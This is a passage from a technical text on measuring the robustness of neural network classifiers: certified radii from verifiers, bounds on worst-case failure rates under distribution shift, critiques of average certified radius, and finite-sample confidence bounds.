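Complete verifiers and bound propagation give a yes-or-no result on whether an input is safe within one radius. Binary search over the radius turns these results into a distance, because an input that is safe within some radius is also safe within every smaller one.

Consider the input at distance 0.5 in the ten-input example. The tester knows that it fails somewhere within 1.6 and proceeds as follows.

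1. At radius 0.8, the verifier returns a failing input.
2. At 0.4, it proves that there is none.
3. At 0.6, it returns a failing input.
4. At 0.5, it runs out of time.

The certified radius is 0.4. The attack distance is at most 0.6, and may be less if the failing input from step 3 lies strictly inside the ball. Without the timeout, the search could have continued until the two values were nearly equal.

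Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, ran such searches on 12 fully connected networks that read the MNIST handwritten digits. They used up to 100 training images and 100 test images per network, and measured distance as the largest change in any pixel. The possible radii ranged from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Their verifier used branch and bound, limited to one hour of processor time per query.

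Binary search over 200 radii needs at most eight queries if every query gets an answer. The search took about 13 queries on average because it had to try other radii whenever a query ran out of time or memory. Each training image took an average of 10,162 seconds of processor time, or 2.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 images would take more than three years on one processor core. Running two queries at once, and cancelling one if the other's result made it unnecessary, cut the average waiting time from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used more processor time.

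For these small networks, 2,240 of the 2,301 searches narrowed the distance to failure to within a single step of 0.002. In the other 61, an unanswered query left a wider gap between the certified radius and the nearest known failure.

### How distances vary across inputs

The resulting radii vary widely between inputs. On one network, the training images had a mean certified radius of 0.072 and a minimum of 0.003. For 11 of the 12 networks, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with a proposed distribution, did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii are normally distributed. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported normal distributions for some networks, but they used incomplete verification, so the distribution of their radii partly reflects how far the verifier fell short of the true radius on each input.

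A log-normal shape gives a formula for the worst-case failure rate. Let M be the mean distance and s the standard deviation of its logarithm. If G(r) = Φ(t), the inputs within r of failure account for a share Φ(t − s) of the total distance. At order 1, the adversary stops when that share equals ε/M, so

V_1(ε) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε/M) + s ) for ε < M.

For the network with mean 0.072, the standard deviation of the radii is 0.038, which makes s about 0.50. Among the images it classifies correctly, an order-1 budget of 0.01 gives a worst-case failure rate of about 28%, and a budget of 0.001 gives 4.4%. At order infinity, a budget of 0.01 gives a rate of only about 0.01%. Reducing the order-1 budget tenfold divides the rate by about six, rather than the roughly three expected from square-root growth, because a log-normal distribution puts very few inputs close to failure. With fewer than 100 images per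 network, the test is a weak check on that part of the curve, since 4.4% corresponds to only about four images.

The shape also affects which network looks safer. At a radius of 0.012, one network was provably correct on all the training images it originally classified correctly, and another on 93% of them. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%, so the second network had the lower order-infinity failure rate.

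Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images in the distribution of radii for any network. Images that were fragile on one network also tended to be fragile on others, with an average rank correlation between two networks of 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Distances measured on one network are therefore a useful but unreliable guide to which images are fragile on another. In separate work on MNIST classifiers, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distribution of radii usually differs significantly between classes. An adversary with one shared budget would then concentrate on the digits closest to failure.

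Verification was much less complete for harder networks. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution, and they took longer to verify. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN resolved no queries for 30% of the correctly classified test images after ordinary training, and for 51% and 62% after two kinds of adversarial training. Such images have a certified radius of zero, so for the network with 62%, the upper bound on the worst-case failure rate among correctly classified images is at least 62%, however small the budget.

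### The reach of verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal on small networks. One long-standing test set contains 186 properties of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Verifying a property originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within the limit of 116 seconds per property.

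The main track had 24 test sets with 3,373 cases in total, compared with 16 test sets a year earlier according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 cases (94%), 1,182 of which had a failing input. That percentage doesn't predict how much of an ordinary test set a verifier would settle, because the organisers' test sets mix easy cases with ones chosen for difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 cases on two CIFAR-100 networks, with a 100-second limit and excluding images that plain bound propagation can handle. Another test set uses two vision transformers, which its contributors shrank to two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each to make verification easier.

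Larger radii are harder to verify. *FocusBranch* (2026), which measures distance as the number of changed pixels, verified 99.8% of its candidate cases at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five, mostly with a limit of 30 minutes per case. The rate fell even though it tested its two hardest networks only at three pixels.

One of the competition's test sets comes from a more complete evaluation. The test set's contributor ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, all trained for certification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At order infinity, the worst-case failure rate is the share of images with a failing input within the budget, so these results bracket it directly. The lower end in the table assumes that the verifier found a failing input for every image it neither certified nor timed out on.

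| Data and budget | Network | Nominal failure rate | Timeouts | Worst-case rate at order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 16.5% | 6.6% | 27.4% to 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 14.6% | 14.3% | 25.4% to 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 42.8% | 1.3% | 63.2% to 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 42.3% | 1.3% | 64.1% to 65.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 58.8% | 2.4% | 69.8% to 72.2% |
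| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 58.1% | 4.0% | 67.6% to 71.7% |

The width of each bracket equals the share of timeouts. In the first two rows, the timeouts make it impossible to tell which network is more robust, since the wide one could be better by up to 8.6 points or worse by up to 12.3. The wide network's timeouts alone, 1,433 of them, used more than 16 days of computing for a single radius.

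A certified radius can also be wrong because of bugs in the software that produced it. The competition counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from one tool, 58 from another and one from α,β-CROWN. A false proof can make an upper limit too low, but some of these cases were claims of failure without a valid example, which can't. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of producing proofs that other software can check.

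### Putting both sides together

For every input, the certified radius b(x) is at most d(x), and the attack distance u(x) is at least d(x). The worst-case rate never rises when distances grow, so at every order and budget

V computed from u ≤ true V ≤ V computed from b.

Both ends of the bracket come from the same nearest-first calculation. Suppose a tester has these results for the four inputs nearest to failure in the ten-input example, and has certified the other six up to a distance of 0.5.

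| Distance to failure | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack distance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Certified radius | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

With the attack distances and an order-1 budget of 0.06, moving the second and third inputs to failure uses 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055. The remaining 0.005 moves a probability of 0.005/0.6 ≈ 0.008 from the fourth input, so the lower end of the bracket is about 30.8%. With the certified radii, moving the second and third inputs uses 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035, and the remaining 0.025 moves a probability of 0.025/0.4 = 0.0625 from the fourth. The upper end is therefore 36.25%, and the true rate of 32% lies between the two.

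The same measurements give a different bracket at each order:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From attack distances | 30.8% | 15.8% | 10% |
| True worst-case rate | 32% | 19% | 10% |
| From certified radii | 36.3% | 24.2% | 10% |

At order infinity, the two ends of the bracket coincide because the verifier has ruled out a failure within 0.06 of every working input, even though most of the distances remain uncertain. The bracket is widest at order 2 because most of the uncertainty is about the input at distance 0.2, and the adversary uses nearly all its budget on that input.

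If the verifier times out at every radius on the safest of the ten inputs, the one at distance 5, that input counts as a failure and the upper end of the bracket rises from 36.25% to 46.25%. An unresolved input raises the upper end by at most its own probability.

Radii that are all too short by the same factor act like a larger budget, just as an overestimated Lipschitz constant does. Replacing b with b/2 in the formula for V_p and writing r = r′/2 turns the bound into

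inf over r′ > 0 of { (2ε/r′)^p + E[ max(0, 1 − (b(X)/r′)^p) ] },

which is the original bound at twice the budget. Halving every radius in the example raises the upper end to 49%, the same as keeping the radii and doubling the budget to 0.12.

This also limits the width of a bracket. If every input's attack distance is at most twice its certified radius, the upper end at budget ε is at most the lower end at budget 2ε. At order 1 the curve is concave, so the upper end exceeds the nominal failure rate by at most twice as much as the lower end does. If the excess grows with the square root of the budget, this factor is about 1.4.

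### Where more verification helps

Let r be the threshold radius in the calculation of the upper end, which is 0.4 in the example. At order 1, raising the certified radius of an input with probability m from b to b′ lowers the upper end by at least

m ( min(b′, r) − min(b, r) ) / r.

Increasing a certified radius beyond r does not lower the upper end of the bracket if the threshold stays the same, although it would raise the average certified radius. For the unresolved input at distance 5, a proof at radius 0.4 is therefore enough to bring the upper end back from 46.25% to 36.25%. Raising the second input's certified radius from 0.1 to its true distance of 0.2 then lowers the upper end to 33.75%.

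The tester doesn't know the true distances, but attack distances limit how much further verification could lower the upper end. An unresolved input with a known failure at distance 0.02 can lower it by only about a twentieth of that input's probability at this threshold, so more hours on it would achieve little. If attacks have found no failure within 0.4 of an input, a proof could remove that input's whole probability from the upper end.

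Among inputs that already have a certificate, a tighter one usually helps most for those near the threshold, which is 0.4 here. If the verifier proves half of every true distance, an input at distance 0.2 has a certified radius of 0.1, and a perfect certificate would lower the upper bound on failure probability by a quarter of that input's probability. At distance 0.4 the reduction is half, and from 0.8 on it is zero because the certified radius already reaches the threshold.

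A tester can therefore start with one query per input at a radius near the expected threshold, and search further only where that query fails. Inputs whose distance to failure is far above the threshold should be the easiest to settle this way, because Bosman and colleagues found that timeouts cluster at radii close to an input's own distance to failure. This also means that verifiers are more likely to time out on inputs near the threshold, where improving the verified radius helps most.

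## The largest shift that a failure target tolerates

Testers often know what failure rate they can accept but not how far the inputs will shift. They can set ρ to the acceptable rate and find the largest transport budget at which the worst-case failure rate stays at or below ρ. This tolerated budget, T(ρ), is a distance, so testers can compare it with the shifts they might see in deployment.

### The cost of reaching the target

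At order 1, the cheapest way to make a share ρ of the probability fail is to move the nearest inputs into F, starting with those that already fail and cost nothing. The adversary can exceed ρ only if its budget is larger than the total cost, so

T(ρ) = ρ × (mean distance to failure of the nearest share ρ of the probability).

For the ten inputs, three targets give these values:

| Permitted failure rate ρ | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
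|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of the nearest share | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.167 |
| Tolerated budget T(ρ) | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.05 |

At ρ = 0.25, the nearest share consists of the inputs at distances 0 and 0.2 and half the probability of the input at 0.3. The budget of 0.06 used so far allows a failure rate of 32%, which exceeds all three targets.

The formula has two exceptions. If ρ is below the nominal failure rate, the formula gives zero, although the system misses the target even without a shift. If at most a share ρ of the probability lies at a finite distance from failure, the system meets the target under any budget.

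When the distances to failure have density g near zero, the increase in the worst-case failure rate is approximately proportional to the square root of the shift budget. Inverting this law gives the largest tolerated budget, T(ρ) ≈ (ρ − G(0))²/(2g). Halving the permitted increase in the failure rate, ρ − G(0), therefore cuts the tolerated budget to about a quarter.

At order 2, the tolerated budget is the square root of the product of ρ and the mean squared distance of the nearest share. At order infinity, the target tolerates every budget below the distance at which G first exceeds ρ. For the ten inputs at ρ = 0.3, that distance is 0.5.

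Certified radii give a lower bound on T(ρ), and attack distances give an upper bound. For the ten inputs, the radii and attack distances that bounded the failure rate also bound T(0.3) between 0.035 and 0.055 at order 1.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) applies the same inversion to losses in general. It measures a model's stability as the size of the smallest perturbation that raises its risk to a chosen threshold. The perturbation can move data points, change their weights or do both, and two parameters set the penalties for these changes. If the penalty for reweighting is infinite, points can only move, as in a Wasserstein ball. A finite penalty also allows shifts that make some kinds of input more common.

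### One condition in two forms

Two groups working independently found this criterion for samples of N equally likely inputs. In Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues, the inputs are sorted by distance to failure, d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_N. For positive budgets, the worst-case rate is at most ρ exactly when

(1/N) × (sum of the ρN smallest distances) ≥ ε.

If ρN is not a whole number, the sum includes a fraction of the next distance. For the ten inputs at ρ = 0.25, ρN is 2.5, so the sum is 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, and dividing by 10 gives 0.035.

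Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, states the condition through conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst given fraction of outcomes. Treating −d(X) as a loss, the condition is

ε/ρ + CVaR_{1−ρ}( −d(X) ) ≤ 0,

where CVaR at level 1 − ρ is the mean of the largest share ρ of losses. The largest values of −d belong to the inputs nearest to failure, so this CVaR is minus their mean distance. The condition therefore requires that mean to be at least ε/ρ. Multiplying by ρ turns the mean into the sum of the ρN smallest distances divided by N, which is the condition of Chen and colleagues. Ho-Nguyen and Wright extend the CVaR form from samples to arbitrary distributions.

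Chen and colleagues derive their version from the nearest-first allocation, while Xie starts from the dual. By the dual, the target holds if some r > 0 satisfies ε/r + E[ max(0, 1 − d(X)/r) ] ≤ ρ. Multiplying by r and rearranging gives

ε ≤ ρr − E[ max(0, r − d(X)) ].

T(ρ) is the largest value of the right-hand side over all r, so any other r still gives a budget that the target tolerates. For the ten inputs, T(0.3) = 0.05, which is reached at r = 0.4, while r = 0.6 gives a budget of 0.04.

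Xie also shows that any system that meets the target at order 1 with budget ε meets it at order infinity with budget ε/ρ, because the mean distance of the nearest share can't exceed the largest distance in that share. The reverse doesn't hold. For the ten inputs at ρ = 0.3, the order-infinity condition holds for every ε below 0.15, but the target tolerates only 0.05 at order 1.

### Comparing two models

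A model's tolerated budget depends only on the share ρ of inputs nearest to failure, so a model with a smaller mean distance can tolerate more shift than one with a larger mean. Model A is the model in the ten-input example. A second, hypothetical model, B, fails on one of the ten inputs, and each of the other nine is 0.5 from failure.

| | Mean distance | T(0.2) | T(0.3) | T(0.5) | T(0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
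| Model A | 1.43 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Model B's mean distance to failure is less than a third of model A's, but B tolerates a larger shift budget for every failure target above 10% and below 54%. B is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a failure rate of at most 30%.

### Average certified radius as a score

Research on randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by adding noise to its inputs, has often ranked models by average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over a test set, counting zero for misclassified inputs. Since T(1) is the mean distance to failure, the average certified radius is a lower bound on the budget that an adversary needs to make every input fail, but hardly anyone sets a failure target of 100%.

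Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using average certified radius. They surveyed 13 papers published at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten of these customised a model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

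Their first argument is that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. Noise never changes its answer, so its certified radius on the inputs it gets right grows without limit as the tester draws more noisy copies. For two equally common classes and noise with a standard deviation of 1, they compare this classifier with one that correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

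| Noisy copies per input | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the constant classifier | 0.565 | 0.750 | 0.913 |
| Score of the other classifier | 0.544 | 0.756 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, and above 200 copies the constant classifier always ranks higher. Ranking by tolerated budget is more sensible. The constant classifier gets half the inputs wrong, so it misses a 10% target even without a shift. The other classifier has a certified radius of 1.28 on every input, computed from the exact 90%, so it tolerates a budget of at least 0.128 at the same target.

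The second argument is that the score increases far more for improvement on easy inputs than on hard ones. With 100,000 noisy copies, raising the share of correct answers from 99% to 99.9% increases an input's certified radius by about 0.7, from 2.3 to 3.0. On a hard input, the share must rise from zero to 76% to add the same amount. An input with a share below 50% adds nothing to the score, so a researcher who wants a higher score has little reason to work on it.

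To test whether this bias could explain published gains, Sun and colleagues trained networks to favour easy inputs. They modified ordinary training on noisy images by discarding hard images partway through, showing images with large certified radii more often, and searching for noise that would make the network fail on easy images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks had a higher average certified radius than every published method in the comparison, at all three noise levels. On ImageNet, their gain over ordinary noise training was 85% to 97% of the best method's gain.

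Their certified accuracies also let us compare the tolerated budgets. At a noise level of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, ordinary noise training scores 0.562 and training that favours easy inputs scores 0.760. The table gives the order-1 budgets, in Euclidean distance, that the certificates guarantee. Certified accuracy is interpolated between the reported radii.

| Permitted failure rate | Ordinary noise training | Favouring easy inputs |
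|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.009 | target already missed |
| 50% | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| 60% | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| 70% | 0.164 | 0.215 |

The network with the lower score has the larger guaranteed budget for failure targets up to about 58%. Both networks fail too often for most uses, but anyone choosing between them would want the lower failure rates.

The evidence against the training methods themselves is weaker. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that recent methods have made real progress by raising certified accuracy at large radii. Ignoring hard images also doesn't always reduce accuracy elsewhere. In their experiments at a noise level of 0.5, discarding hard images without the other two changes raised certified accuracy at every radius where it was above zero.

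They propose two replacements for the score. The first is the best certified accuracy at any noise level, reported for each radius. This is useful for comparing training methods, but it doesn't give the tolerated budget of any one classifier. The second is the distribution, across inputs, of the share of correct answers under noise. At a fixed noise level, the certified radius is an increasing function of that share, so this distribution determines a guaranteed budget for every target.

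Later papers use both kinds of measure. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats average certified radius as an important quantity, alongside certified accuracy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports the fraction of inputs that are classified correctly and certified beyond each of several radii.

The mean distance has a similar weakness when used as a training objective. Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite a result by Fawzi and colleagues that a lower error rate goes with a lower mean distance, and say this is why researchers seldom maximise the mean distance.

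### Designing for a failure target

The tolerated budget can also guide system design. In a chance-constrained program, a planner chooses the cheapest design whose failure probability is at most ρ. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) gives examples such as a power company that limits the probability of a shortage and a retailer that limits the probability of running out of stock. Cautious planners typically set ρ to 5% or less. The distributionally robust version requires the limit to hold for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius ε, so the design's tolerated budget must be at least ε.

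Suppose a power company has ten equally likely records of peak demand: the whole numbers from 91 to 99, and 150 from an exceptional day. A shortage occurs when demand reaches the capacity x, and the company permits shortages in 20% of cases. Without any shift, a capacity just above 98 is enough, because only the records of 99 and 150 then cause shortages.

Suppose the budget is 0.5 units of demand. With capacity x, the distance to failure of a record D is max(0, x − D), and the two smallest distances must add up to at least 0.5 × 10 = 5. The record of 150 still causes a shortage, so its distance is zero. Therefore x − 99 must be at least 5, and the company needs a capacity of 104.

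For more complicated designs, the maximum in the distance formula makes the problem hard, because solving it requires choosing which records to let fail. Dropping the maximum makes the problem easier but can make the design much more expensive. In the example, the record of 150 would then contribute a negative distance, the condition would become (x − 150) + (x − 99) ≥ 5, and the company would have to build a capacity of 127.

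Chen and colleagues keep the maximum and give each record a binary variable that indicates whether the design may fail on that record. For linear safety conditions, this gives a mixed-integer program that standard software can solve. An ordinary chance-constrained program on N records already needs N binary variables, so robustness adds only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints. They also show that two popular approximations, one based on CVaR, can give much worse designs than the exact program.

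Even the ordinary problem is NP-hard in general, as Küçükyavuz and Jiang point out, and solvers can struggle with many records. Xie therefore also uses simpler conditions. The order-infinity condition with budget ε/ρ is necessary, so it gives a lower limit on the cost. Requiring every record to be at least ε/ρ from failure is sufficient, so any design that meets this requirement is safe. Xie reports that on large problems such approximations together led to better solutions than the exact program.

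### Training a classifier to tolerate more shift

Ho-Nguyen and Wright apply the criterion to training. For a target ρ, let ε be the largest budget that a classifier in the chosen family can tolerate. They prove in Theorem 2.6 that if ε is positive and finite, the lowest worst-case error rate at that budget is ρ, and the classifiers that achieve it maximise the mean distance to failure over the share ρ of inputs nearest to failure. Except at small budgets, where only the closest correct input matters, training therefore increases the average distance to failure for a whole group of nearby inputs.

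For a linear classifier with two classes, the distances have a simple formula. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b. In Euclidean distance,

d(x, y) = max(0, y(w·x + b)) / ‖w‖.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the predictions nor the distances. One can therefore choose the scale so that ‖w‖ equals the price λ in the dual. The product λd is then max(0, y(w·x + b)), and training against the worst case becomes

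minimise ε‖w‖ + E[ L( y(w·X + b) ) ],

where L(m) is 1 for m ≤ 0, 1 − m for m between 0 and 1, and 0 for larger m. This ramp loss had appeared in earlier work on classifiers that resist outliers. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is the same for positive m but keeps growing as a point moves farther onto the wrong side.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright compared the two losses on synthetic data with ten dimensions and 10,000 training points. A plane through the origin determined the correct labels. They then corrupted about 5%, 10% or 15% of the points, all on one side of the plane, by reversing their labels and moving them farther from the plane. They repeated this 20 times for each of three distributions and tested the classifiers on 100,000 uncorrupted points.

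As the corruption increased, the test error of the hinge-loss classifier rose sharply, while that of the ramp-loss classifier was much more stable. The mean distance of the nearest share was also at least as large with the ramp loss for every ρ, so the ramp-loss classifier tolerated at least as much shift at every target. The corruption was well suited to exposing a weakness of the hinge loss, which gives mislabelled points far from the plane a large influence. The corruption also lies outside the Wasserstein ball used in training, because label-preserving transport can't reverse a label. The experiment therefore shows that the ramp-loss classifier resists bad training data, which the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover.

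The ramp loss is hard to minimize because it isn't convex. A misclassified point has a loss of 1 however far it is from the boundary, so it gives the search no direction for improvement, and the search can stop at a poor solution. A mixed-integer program can find the best solution, but only for training sets of limited size.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smoothed the ramp slightly and used standard gradient methods. To check for poor solutions, they started from 20 random points on each of ten uncorrupted datasets and recorded how many training points were enough for all the starts to reach the same solution. For one normal distribution, this took about 800 points in 5 dimensions and 6,400 in 40. For a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, it took 1,600 points in 5 dimensions and 12,800 in 40.

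They also prove that, in one special case, gradient descent can't get stuck at a wrong solution. The density of the inputs must be the same in every direction from the origin, a plane through the origin must determine the labels, and the classifier must have b = 0. The only point where the gradient is zero then gives the correct plane, and w = 0, where the gradient doesn't exist, isn't a minimum. The proof uses the full distribution rather than a sample, and it doesn't extend to neural networks, whose distances to failure have no such simple formula.

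## From a sample of inputs to a claim about the population

Testers have only a finite sample from the nominal distribution P, such as 10,000 test images, and a worst-case failure rate computed from it covers only shifts of that sample. A claim about deployment has to account for both sampling error, which is the difference between the sample and P, and the later shift from P to the inputs the deployed system will receive.

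### One radius for two gaps

Researchers use Wasserstein balls to account for both sampling error and distribution shift. Kuhn and colleagues centre the ball on the sample and treat ε as the largest estimation error they want to guard against. Sinha and colleagues centre it on the true distribution and use the radius for shifts away from it. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but doesn't reduce a shift caused by something like a worn lens.

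Suppose a tester wants a single ball around the sample to cover both the gap between the sample and P and the shift away from P. By the triangle inequality, any distribution within ε of P is within ε plus the distance between P and the sample. If the radius equals only the expected shift, the ball may miss the shifted distribution and even P. If the tester follows sampling theory and shrinks the radius as the sample grows, the protection against shift shrinks too. A radius equal to the sum of the two distances is valid, but the result is useful only if the distance between the sample and P is small.

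### How far a sample lies from its source

For images, the sampling part, which is the distance between the sampled inputs and their source, is very large. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds this distance for finite samples, at every order and in every dimension. At order 1 in three or more dimensions, the distance between n sampled inputs and a source spread over a bounded region shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/k), where k is the number of dimensions. Kuhn and colleagues note that no other distribution on n points approaches the source at a faster rate.

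Halving the distance therefore takes about 2^k times as many inputs, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions, about 1,000 times as many in ten, and about 10^925 times as many for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers. Increasing the sample from one image to 10,000 multiplies n^(−1/k) by 0.997.

As an artificial example, suppose P produces pictures whose 3,072 values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Turning P into the sample requires moving every picture to a sampled one, so the W_1 distance between them is at least the average distance from a new picture to the closest sampled one. In Euclidean distance, a new picture lies about 22.6 units from any given sampled picture, and the closest of 10,000 is less than one unit nearer. Bai and colleagues used a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for images of this size. A ball around the sample that covers both the distance to P and a shift of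 0.5 would need a radius of more than 22, and the worst-case failure rate would be 100% for any system whose mean distance to failure is smaller than that radius.

Real photographs vary much less than random pixels. But even if they lay on a surface of only 20 dimensions, halving the distance would take about a million times as many photographs.

### Results that avoid the slow rate

Kuhn and colleagues point out that a ball containing P is enough for a guarantee but isn't required, because the worst-case loss in the ball only has to be at least as large as the true loss. If a loss has standard deviation s, its average over n inputs is typically off by about s/√n. If the worst case in a ball of radius ε adds about Lε to the average, a radius of roughly s/(L√n) makes up for this error in any number of dimensions.

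*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) develops this idea into what it presents as the first finite-sample guarantee for general losses that avoids the slow rate. The analysis uses the loss's Lipschitz constant or the size of its gradient to measure how much the loss varies. Neither measure is useful for a failure indicator, so the result doesn't transfer directly to failure rates. The guarantee also uses the whole radius for sampling error, leaving none for a later shift.

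Sinha and colleagues treat the two gaps separately. For a bounded loss, their Theorem 3 shows that the worst-case loss over a ball around the true distribution is at most the worst-case formula on the sample plus a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√n. The theorem holds for all settings of the model's parameters at once, including the one that training selects, so the sampling term depends on the size of the model. Under their conditions, it scales as √(d/n) for d parameters and n inputs. With a million parameters and 10,000 inputs, √(d/n) is 10, which is too large to give a useful bound on a loss between 0 and 1.

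A tester who evaluates one finished model on fresh inputs doesn't need to cover every parameter setting.

### A bound for every radius at once

The worst-case failure rate V_p(ε) depends on P only through the distance distribution G, so the tester needs to estimate only a one-dimensional distribution, however many pixels an input has.

Let Ĝ(r) be the share of n sampled inputs that lie within r of failure. If the inputs are independent draws from P and the model was fixed beforehand, the one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives

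P( G(r) > Ĝ(r) + a for some r ) ≤ e^(−2na²),

provided that the right-hand side is at most 1/2. For 95% confidence, the tester sets the right-hand side to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives 2na² = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so

a = √( ln 20 / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000, this is √(3.00/20,000) ≈ 0.012. A confidence level of 95% means that at most 5% of the samples the tester might have drawn give a false bound.

The allowance is the same for every system. If G has no jumps, replacing each distance d with G(d) keeps the distances in the same order and makes them uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The largest error of Ĝ therefore has the same distribution as for a uniform sample. Jumps in G can only make the error smaller.

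To carry the allowance over to the worst-case rate, write V̂_p(ε) for the rate computed from the sample. The formula for V_p contains a weighted average of G over radii from 0 to r. Raising G by a everywhere raises that average by a, so with 95% confidence

V_p(ε) ≤ V̂_p(ε) + a for every order p and every budget ε.

The tester can choose the order and the budget after seeing the data. If the ten inputs in the example were a random sample, a would be 0.39, and the order-1 bound at a budget of 0.06 would rise from 32% to 71%. With 10,000 inputs and the same mix of distances, the bound would be 33.2%.

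Certified radii can replace the distances here too. Attack distances give a lower bound once the allowance is subtracted. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are independent draws from a population, the lower bounds for the ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues attacked fall from 87.1% to 85.9% at order 1 and from 74.8% to 73.6% at order 2. These two bounds hold together with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in an upper and a lower bound together, ln 40 replaces ln 20, which raises the allowance to 0.014.

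### When no sampled input is near failure

An allowance of 1.2 percentage points is too large for a system that rarely fails. A tester who fixes one radius r in advance can do much better. Let q be the probability that the verifier can't certify an input at r. The chance that it certifies all n sampled inputs is (1 − q)^n. This is below 5% if q exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because ln 20 is about 3. With 95% confidence, q is therefore at most 3/n, and the two-term bound from certified radii becomes

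V_p(ε) ≤ 3/n + (ε/r)^p.

Suppose the tester fixes r = 0.5, and the verifier then certifies all 10,000 sampled inputs at that radius. For a budget of 0.005, the order-1 bound is 0.0003 + 0.01, or 1.03%, and the order-2 bound is 0.0003 + 0.0001, or 0.04%. With the DKW allowance in place of 3/n, the bounds would be about 2.2% and 1.2%.

If the verifier fails to certify some of the inputs, the Clopper–Pearson limit replaces 3/n. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines this limit as the largest probability at which the chance of a count as low as the observed one is still above the permitted level, here 5%. The table gives upper limits on q for 10,000 inputs.

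| Uncertified inputs | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one fixed radius | 0.03% | 0.17% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| DKW, all radii | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 11.2% |

The fixed radius makes a large difference only when uncertified inputs are rare.

### Choosing the radius after seeing the data

The Clopper–Pearson limits hold for a radius chosen in advance. If a tester computes the bound at 20 radii and reports the lowest, the reported bound may be false more than 5% of the time. The tester can correct for this by listing the 20 radii beforehand and allowing each a risk of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The limit for zero uncertified inputs then rises from about 3/n to about 6/n, because ln 400 is about 6. The DKW bound needs no such correction.

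The limit of 3/n holds with the same confidence even if the tester sees the data first and then picks the largest radius at which the verifier certified every sampled input. The limit is false only if all n inputs miss the 3/n of the population with the smallest certified radii, and the chance of that is still (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5%.

Testing more inputs because the result was disappointing also breaks the guarantee. Voráček discusses this problem for the noisy copies used in randomised smoothing, where a tester who has used the whole permitted risk on one test can't run another. A confidence sequence solves this by giving a series of limits that all hold together with the stated confidence, so the tester can stop at any time. In one construction, the tester updates the limit only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and allows a risk of α/(k(k + 1)) at size 2^k, so that the risks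 add up to α. Applied to test inputs with α = 0.05, this gives a limit of about 8.2/8,192, or 0.10%, if all of the first 8,192 inputs are certified. A test planned for exactly that number would give 0.04%.

Retraining the model on the test inputs, or adjusting it until they all pass, breaks the guarantee because the sample is then no longer independent of the model.

### Inputs that are not independent

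Ten thousand frames from one car journey contain far less information than frames from 10,000 journeys. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) proves bounds for data that come in groups. In its setting, many clients, such as phones, test a model, each on its own kind of data. The clients are drawn independently from a population, but inputs from the same client resemble one another.

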